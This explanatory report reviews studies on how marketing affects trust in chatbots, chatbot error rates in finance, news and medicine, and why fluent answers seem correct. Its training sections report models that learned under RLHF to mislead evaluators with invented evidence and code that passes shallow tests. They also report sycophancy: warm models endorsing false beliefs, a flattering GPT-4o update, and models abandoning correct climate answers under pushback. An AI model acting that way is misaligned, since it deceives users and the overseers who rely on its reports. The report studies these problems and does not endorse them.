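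Among participants who saw the energy label, those who chose the three-star version were less satisfied than the others (a median of 5.33 compared with 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 compared with 5.33), even though both groups had used the same model. The researchers call this a placebo effect, after the medical term for a response to a treatment with no active ingredient. But participants chose their own version, so the people who cared about energy may also have been harder to please. The two groups wrote a similar number of prompts of similar length, though the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in either.

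Older experiments also found that descriptions matter, though not always in the way an advertiser would want. Morabito and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett as evidence that what people hear beforehand affects how readily they accept an AI system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a holiday with a travel bot that was really a trained customer-support worker typing replies. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and others read that it was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. The workers didn't know which description each participant had read.

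People expected a more usable bot when it was described as a professional or an executive (an average of 3.10 out of 5) than when it was described as a toddler or a teenager (2.41). People who read no description expected almost as much as the first group (2.99), so the impressive descriptions added little to what people already assumed. After the conversation, the order reversed. People who had expected a toddler or a teenager rated the bot's usability higher than those who had expected a professional or an executive (4.02 compared with 3.58) and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 compared with 3.42).

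According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so praising a product raises its later ratings. According to contrast theory, people notice the difference between expectation and experience, so praise makes disappointment more likely. Khadpe and colleagues' results on competence fit contrast theory, while Klesel and Messer's fit assimilation. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, oversold users were disappointed but still viewed the model more favorably than other users did.

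The results may differ partly because the travel bot's work was easier to judge. A traveller can see whether a bot has found a hotel with a spa, but the quality of a chatbot's prose is harder to assess. A competent human also played the travel bot, and was almost certain to do better than a toddler. In a separate study, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more inclined to try systems that sounded competent. A company might therefore gain customers by overselling, even if some later leave disappointed.

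In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives rather than its ability. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that they asked 310 people to talk to a mental health companion. They told one group that the companion cared about users, another that it had no motives and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that responds to keywords.

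Most people in the first two groups believed what they had heard (88% and 79%), but only 44% of the third group did. People who had heard that the chatbot cared rated its mental health advice more highly. They also wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly, which made the description partly true. The effects were stronger with GPT-3, which could respond to a user's tone in more ways than ELIZA. In principle, a false belief about a modern chatbot could therefore lead to conversations that seem to confirm it.

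### Descriptions that changed little

Critics often argue that journalists and companies mislead people by writing that AI "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles explaining either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these packets described AI in human-like terms, and the other half covered the same material in neutral terms. In one article, for example, the researchers replaced a phrase about how models "think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them".

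Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI in society, such as whether it would replace doctors and who should be responsible when it causes harm. The wording made little difference to their answers. The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

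A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Because a single reading session could change opinions, the finding that wording had no effect is more convincing, though years of exposure might still have a slow effect. Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether participants would trust a particular chatbot, but they cite two earlier studies of AI products in which human-like or trust-related wording had no overall effect on people's judgements.

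Explicit claims about a product can also have a limited effect. "AI washing" means exaggerating the AI in a product. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers told them that it had three versions: one with no support, one that used AI to predict and smooth their movements, and one that adjusted to their heart rate and perspiration. They also staged a small setup error to make the AI more believable, and none of the students suspected a trick.

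On a seven-point scale, the students rated their expected performance at 3.61 with the plain mouse and at 5.57 and 5.64 with the two "AI" versions. But they missed 9.0% of targets with the plain mouse and 8.2% and 9.0% with the "AI" versions, and their speed hardly varied. Their ratings of workload and usability after each round didn't differ reliably either. With 28 people, the researchers could expect to detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one.

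In interviews, however, most of the students said they had noticed some AI support, and several described the first "AI" version as smoother or faster. People may give a product the same usability score as before and still believe that its AI helped them, so whether researchers find an effect depends partly on how they ask.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate claims about ability from human-like wording. A page that gives a model top marks for reasoning makes a claim about what the model can do, while an article that uses the word "think" in passing doesn't imply that one chatbot is better than another. The mouse came with an explicit claim, which raised expectations sharply. But people who use a mouse every day can see at once whether they have hit the target, so their expectations may affect their ratings less. Chatbot users often get no such feedback. By this reasoning,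 OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 to an expert is more likely to affect users than the word "thinking" in an article about how models work. Nobody has compared the two directly, and a product name such as "GPT-5 thinking" falls somewhere between an ability claim and human-like wording.

### The untested link to wrong answers

None of these experiments measured whether people accepted more false statements after reading a flattering description. The experiment with funny acronyms had no correct answers, and the one with the mouse involved no advice. Copying from the chatbot is a form of reliance, but it is over-reliance only if what the person copies is wrong.

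Morabito and colleagues explain why their result on quality may not apply to factual questions. In their tasks, the model produced usable work regardless of how people felt about it. When a chatbot gives advice, the user has to decide whether to accept it, so a change in trust can directly change how often the user is right. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that overselling is harmless when people ask about medicines or tax.

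The closest evidence comes from an older kind of AI. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), a program helped participants tell real faces from computer-generated ones. People agreed slightly more with a program that was right 60% of the time when researchers falsely described it as 90% accurate, and they agreed less with a 90% accurate program when it was described as 60% accurate. Because the weaker program was wrong 40% of the time, overstating its accuracy probably led people to accept more wrong answers, but the overall rate of agreement doesn't show how much of the increase came from them. People also noticed quality for themselves, agreeing more with the better program even when told it was only 60% accurate.

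Other research suggests that a description may change users' opinions without changing their behaviour. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, who called an ordinary statistical model "AI". The label changed what people thought of the model but not how much they followed its advice.

Nobody appears to have tested whether advertising for a chatbot makes people accept more wrong answers. Several older experiments found that people rely more on a system when they are told it is more accurate, but those systems gave fixed advice, such as a single prediction. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, write that earlier studies of persuasion by language models had not systematically varied either the accuracy people were told about or the accuracy they saw. Their own study varied the accuracy people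 saw, whereas marketing mainly concerns the accuracy people are told about.

Researchers could directly test how advertising affects reliance on a chatbot by showing one group a real advertisement and another a plain description, then giving both groups the same chatbot and the same questions. Using Schemmer and colleagues' method, they could have people answer each question before and after seeing the chatbot's advice, and count how many correct answers each group abandoned after bad advice. They would also need to count how often each group rejected good advice, since an advertisement might reduce under-reliance too.

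### What this means for leaderboards

Companies often advertise a model's rank on leaderboards based on users' votes. Morabito and colleagues argue that such votes partly measure how well a company has managed expectations. This is a serious concern for some kinds of rating, but it applies less to LMArena, the best-known leaderboard, than they suggest.

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one before seeing their names. A voter who doesn't know which answer came from the famous model can't favour it because of its reputation. Morabito and colleagues instead had each participant rate a single model after reading its name. They acknowledge that hiding a name works only if users can't recognise the model from its answers. A regular user might recognise a model's style, and nobody knows how often this affects the votes.

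Ratings of a named product, such as satisfaction surveys, app reviews and the thumbs-up buttons inside chatbots, are more exposed to the effects of reputation. Suppose a company asks its staff to try two assistants for a month, one from a famous maker and one unknown. The scores will reflect both the assistants and what the staff had heard about them. The company can't correct for this by taking a point off the famous one, because a strong reputation may raise its score, as assimilation theory predicts, or lower it through disappointment. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the names or, where that is impossible, asking people beforehand what they expect and allowing for it in the analysis.

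Model names still need to be hidden when AI judges replace the human voters. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), researchers put false model names on texts and asked chatbots to choose between them. Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%.

Even when a leaderboard's votes are perfectly blind, publishing a model's rank affects later opinions of it. Morabito and colleagues' landing pages showed reasoning and creativity scores from LMArena, and those pages changed people's ratings of the model before they had tried it. A buyer who has seen the rankings will therefore learn more from comparing answers with the model names hidden than from a trial with the names showing.

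## How often chatbots are wrong, and why wrong answers sound like right ones

Whether people trust a chatbot too much depends on how often it is wrong. In 2026 tests, error rates ranged from about one answer in twenty to nearly nine in ten, depending on the questions, the model and what the testers counted as a failure. Wrong answers usually read just like right ones, partly because of how companies train chatbots.

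### Questions about money

Some of the worst recent results concern personal finance. For *Artificial Authority* (2026), the British technology company Saturn put 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings to 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked each question five times and assessed more than 10,000 answers. The table gives the failure rates from Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The headline figures leave out one retired model.

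| Models | Questions | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 current models | All | 57% |
| All 17 current models | Easiest (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
| All 17 current models | Hard (several parts, interacting tax rules) | 88% |
| Free models | All | 63% |
| Paid models | All | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | All | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (best free model) | All | 56% |
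| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall) | All | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | Hard | 67% |

Saturn marked strictly, passing an answer only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that the testers required. Generally incomplete answers made up 37.1% of the failures, and answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up another 18.4%, so roughly a third of all answers failed because something was missing. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures, or about one answer in 30. An omission can be expensive if it makes a saver miss a deadline, but the 57% failure rate doesn't mean that chatbots state falsehoods more than half the time.

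Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it stands to gain if the public doubts general-purpose chatbots, but its examples are still worrying. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, describes an answer in which Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension tax rule wrong. Anyone who followed it could have faced a £17,500 tax charge. In another answer, a model made up a rule that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Sarah Coles of the investment company AJ Bell said some advisers had heard from clients asking whether unusual AI suggestions had already caused them problems. Her account is anecdotal and doesn't show how many people lost money.

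### Public services and news

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found more mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, consistency from day to day, and balance on civic questions.

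Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, which would mislead a reader in Scotland if the answer described England. In a few cases, a chatbot gave inconsistent answers to the same question, so a user who gets a good answer one day could occasionally get a worse one the next.

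The best-known figures on news are older. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of how chatbots handled its own journalism, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then repeated the test with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports how journalists working in 14 languages assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs. They found at least one significant issue of any kind in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major errors of accuracy in 20%. The trade press headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* was therefore inaccurate, because the 45% includes issues other than errors. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

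Chatbots were already improving at the time. At the BBC, the only broadcaster with comparable results from both rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU. In a later study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, the company Forum AI asked more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also said that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure is harder to use because it counts false answers together with answers that merely cited a weak website.

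*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports much better results. Over 14 days in February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC reports published the same day. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and people rarely give a chatbot a list of options to choose from. In a parallel test without options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

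Developers' own figures vary just as widely. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal benchmark. In December 2025, Google launched the FACTS Leaderboard, a benchmark covering four kinds of factual task, and even the best models were wrong about one time in three (Hacks/Hackers, *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, 2025). Benchmark designers often choose difficult questions, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Error rates on such tests are probably higher than in everyday use, but nobody can say by how much without a sample of what people ask chatbots.

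### Better than a search engine

Chatbots look better when testers compare them with the tools people would otherwise use. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. One question in the second group asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

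The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR then compared how often chatbots and search engines failed completely. A chatbot failed completely if it never challenged the story, and a search engine did so if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed this way less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

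Some of the partial failures would be easy to miss. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It said that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end.

NPR's results were close to NewsGuard's, despite NPR's more upbeat headline. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The two tests used different claims and rules, but both found that chatbots fell short on roughly a quarter of the prompts. Full Fact (2026) also found several models repeating misinformation about fake images and false claims online, in some cases after the charity had published its own articles about them. Chatbots that fail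 a quarter of the time may still be better than a page of search results, but that failure rate may be too high for someone who expects an expert.

### Why a brilliant proof says little about a pension question

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed a month later, settling perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. People may naturally assume that a system capable of such work can also answer everyday questions, such as how a student loan works.

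One difference is that a program can check a proof but not most answers about pensions. OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, software that verifies every logical step. With a checker like this, researchers can run a model many times and keep the attempt that works, and developers can train models on large numbers of problems that a computer can mark. Someone asking a chatbot about a pension sees only one attempt. They also need to know how often the model is right, and a published proof shows only that a model succeeded once.

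Many everyday questions also depend more on finding the right information than on reasoning about it. In 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers in the BBC news test, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it answered from a source on the same theme that gave different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always drew the correct answer from it.

Chatbot accuracy can differ widely between languages. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six BBC services, but 79.3% for the Hindi one. Stanford HAI attributes the gap to search, since the models read Hindi well. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12%. NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin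 Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 11 chatbots repeating pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English.

Small changes to a question can matter even more. In part of the BBC news test, the researchers added one false detail to each question, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59%, but its searches often found the right facts anyway.

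Half of NPR's questions also rested on a falsehood, but the chatbots handled those much better, probably because fact-checkers had already written about those stories, whereas nobody has published a correction of a detail that a researcher just made up. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A chatbot may therefore correct a well-known lie but miss a user's honest mistake about an obscure subject.

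Ability carries over between subjects to some extent. In Saturn's test, paid models did better than free ones, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Someone choosing between two models can reasonably prefer the one that is stronger overall, but can't tell from its performance in mathematics how often it will be wrong about tax.

### A medical test with real users

In most of these tests, researchers wrote the questions and marked the replies. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when ordinary people ask the questions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while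 a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, partly because they often left out important symptoms. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but a chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

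But the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, often alongside wrong ones, and many participants left it out of their final answer. Some failures were therefore cases of under-reliance. The participants lacked discrimination as defined earlier, meaning they couldn't tell which of the chatbot's suggestions were likely to be right.

These models date from 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants were also acting out a scenario and were not ill. The comparison still matters for anyone reading a company's medical benchmark, because a model's score when it works alone may be far from what its users achieve.

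### Why models guess

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, explains why models often guess instead. Its argument has two parts, which correspond to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. With enough examples, it rarely gets spelling or grammar wrong, because they follow patterns. It can't work out a stranger's birthday that way, so if the training text hardly mentions the date, the model has to guess, as it did with the town library's opening year. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones. They also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there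 exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the second part of the argument is that most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. If the test deducts one point for an error, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and "I don't know" scores higher.

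The table extends the calculation. Silence earns 0 in every case.

| Chance that the guess is right | No deduction for errors | One point deducted | Three points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If a test deducts one point for each wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the test deducts three points, the threshold is 75%. In general, a test meant to elicit answers only above a certainty of *t* should deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the deduction in each benchmark's instructions so that models can adjust. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

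OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models when it announced the paper. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer only 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If the leaderboard also deducted one point for each error, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

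NewsGuard's audits show a similar trade-off in chatbots that people use. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of replies with false claims rose from 18% to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If all the other replies were correct, the share of correct replies also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots had also gained access to the live web, so a greater willingness to guess doesn't fully explain the change. Whatever the cause, users were getting more false replies, with nothing to show them which ones were false.

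Testers, like the benchmarks, can hide the difference between declining to answer and giving a false answer by counting both as failures. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Censorship is a bad reason to decline, but a reader is still better off with no answer than with a false one.

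The argument about grading has limits. Companies don't have to train their models to do well on public benchmarks, and OpenAI seems to have already accepted slightly lower scores for fewer errors with GPT-5-thinking-mini. Deducting points for wrong answers helps only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Users may also prefer a chatbot that always answers, in which case companies would still have a commercial reason to build one even if benchmarks improved.

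The grading also doesn't explain why the guesses sound so sure. A model could write "this is a guess" before its answer and still earn the point, so right-or-wrong grading neither rewards nor penalizes the warning. To explain the tone, we need to look at how companies train models on people's opinions.

### Training on human ratings

To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from it. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, an answer that only looks good gets the same reward.

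*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to spot a model's wrong answers. The models answered questions about a long passage and wrote computer programs, and evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the answers, but the models hadn't become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

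The models had learned to make their mistakes harder to find. On the reading task, they picked out or invented evidence for a wrong answer and built a consistent argument for that answer. On the programming task, they wrote code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run but failed on other inputs. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, which emerged because it earned higher scores.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were small even in 2024 and developers have since added a lot of training on tasks that a computer can mark, where persuasion isn't rewarded. Most requests for advice aren't marked this way, though, so the underlying problem remains. Reward models can also favour confidence directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues showing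 that these models often prefer highly confident answers whether or not they are correct, so a chatbot trained with such a reward model will learn to sound sure.

### Warmth and agreement

Companies also train chatbots to be pleasant, and this can make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable…*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten in a warmer style. They tested the original and warm versions on general facts, common myths, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

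Retraining by itself might have damaged the models, so the researchers also trained some of them to be cold. The cold versions were about as accurate as the originals, which suggests that warmth was the cause. The warm models still did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who looked only at those tests wouldn't have noticed the problem.

The researchers used their own training method, so the effect may differ in size in commercial products. But something similar happened in one in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training that kept this tendency in check.

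Newer models still abandon correct answers when users push back. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models did this after first answering accurately about the climate. This is a particular problem for careful users, because someone who questions a correct answer may receive a polite, fluent and false correction.

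### More confident in their own answers

A user who isn't convinced by the prose might ask the chatbot how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give a reason to be wary of the reply. They tested six downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

The researchers first compared each model after it had learned to predict text with the same model after further training as a chatbot. By a simple average of their figures, accuracy rose from 68% to 73% when the chatbot versions answered in the usual chat format. But the models' confidence became a much worse guide to their accuracy. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 6 points to 22, and in the smallest Gemma model it rose from 6 points to 42.

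The researchers then showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes, in identical words, as part of the user's message. The researchers asked about all four options, so most of the answers were wrong.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave their confidence as a percentage, 27 points when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", and 16 points when the researchers used the models' underlying probabilities instead of what they wrote. The difference varied greatly between models. When they gave percentages, the larger Qwen model was 35 points more confident in its own answers, while the larger Llama model was less than two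 points more confident.

The researchers didn't test the latest versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the same numbers may not apply to them. The experiment also measured the models' estimates of whether an answer was right, not the tone of their writing. But a person who types "Are you sure?" is asking about an answer that the chatbot has just presented as its own, and these models were most overconfident when judging answers presented that way.

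## Why people take fluent answers for correct ones

People often ask chatbots about things they can't judge for themselves, so they rely on how well the answer is written. This works fairly well with human authors, because someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to write about it clearly and at length. A chatbot writes clearly even when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how several features of chatbot answers affect readers, but most of their experiments changed more than one feature at a time.

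### Ease of reading

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. In a related study from 2006, Daniel Oppenheimer found that readers thought an author less intelligent when a text used needlessly complicated words or a font that was hard to read.

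When a statement is easy to read, readers seem to take that as a sign that it is familiar or that its author is competent. This is often reasonable. A statement feels easier to read when we have seen it before, and people repeat the true location of a city more often than any particular false one. Someone who explains a tax rule clearly has probably understood it. But a language model writes smoothly whether or not it has learned a fact, such as the year the town library opened. Its mistakes lack the hesitation and muddle that often show when a person is bluffing.

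### Length and stated confidence

A long answer suggests that its author knows a lot, and a confident one suggests that the author has good grounds. These signs are somewhat reliable in people, because a bluffer tends to run out of things to say and someone who is often confidently wrong loses credibility with friends and colleagues. They are less reliable in a chatbot, which can easily add another hundred words and whose confident tone partly reflects what was rated highly in training.

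The most detailed evidence on both cues comes from a study by Steyvers and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read some of the questions and answers, along with the explanations the models wrote by default. They then estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the models' own probabilities.

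The table compares their estimates with those probabilities. It also includes a later test in which the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | The model's | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
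| Discrimination (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | The model's | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| | People's, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. People who read the default explanations scored about 0.6, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the models' probabilities scored about 0.75 or more. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the default explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

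On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was about two to two and a half times the models', mainly because people were too confident. On the trivia questions it was only slightly larger. The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. The researchers selected questions from across the range of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample of 5,000. Someone with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have expected too much of it on the selected questions. The selection doesn't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones in the same set.

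In the second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote nine kinds of explanation for each answer, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated the answer and the level of confidence but gave no reasons.

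People's confidence closely followed the confidence expressed in the text. It also rose with length, although the longer versions gave the same answers and so were no more accurate. The extra text didn't help people spot errors either. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a chatbot's wording matched its confidence, using only the ratings from cases where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Both gaps narrowed, as the table shows. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. But for GPT-3.5, even the average over all the cut-offs they tried was better than the result for default explanations.

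Matched wording helped participants tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but their own answers didn't improve, because they still didn't know the correct ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers about it.

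Newer models have replaced the three models tested, so the size of the gaps may be different now. The effects of length and stated confidence depend more on readers, who have probably changed less.

### Conversational manner

We expect a good conversation partner to answer our question and respond to what we said. When a person does this, it is some evidence that they understand the subject, which is one reason examiners question students face to face. A chatbot can give a relevant reply to almost any question, so relevance is weak evidence that the facts in its reply are right.

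In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that people rated false health information as more credible when the assistant providing it was more conversational. The 477 participants believed they were helping to try out a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

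The researchers explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to apply it. People in this study trusted the machine more when it seemed less machine-like, although people sometimes trust machines because they think machines are objective.

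Liao and Sundar also tested a tool for verifying the answer. One group saw only a small warning icon, a second had to click a verification button before continuing, a third could click the button or ignore it, and a fourth had no tool. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the tool may not fully explain their lower trust.

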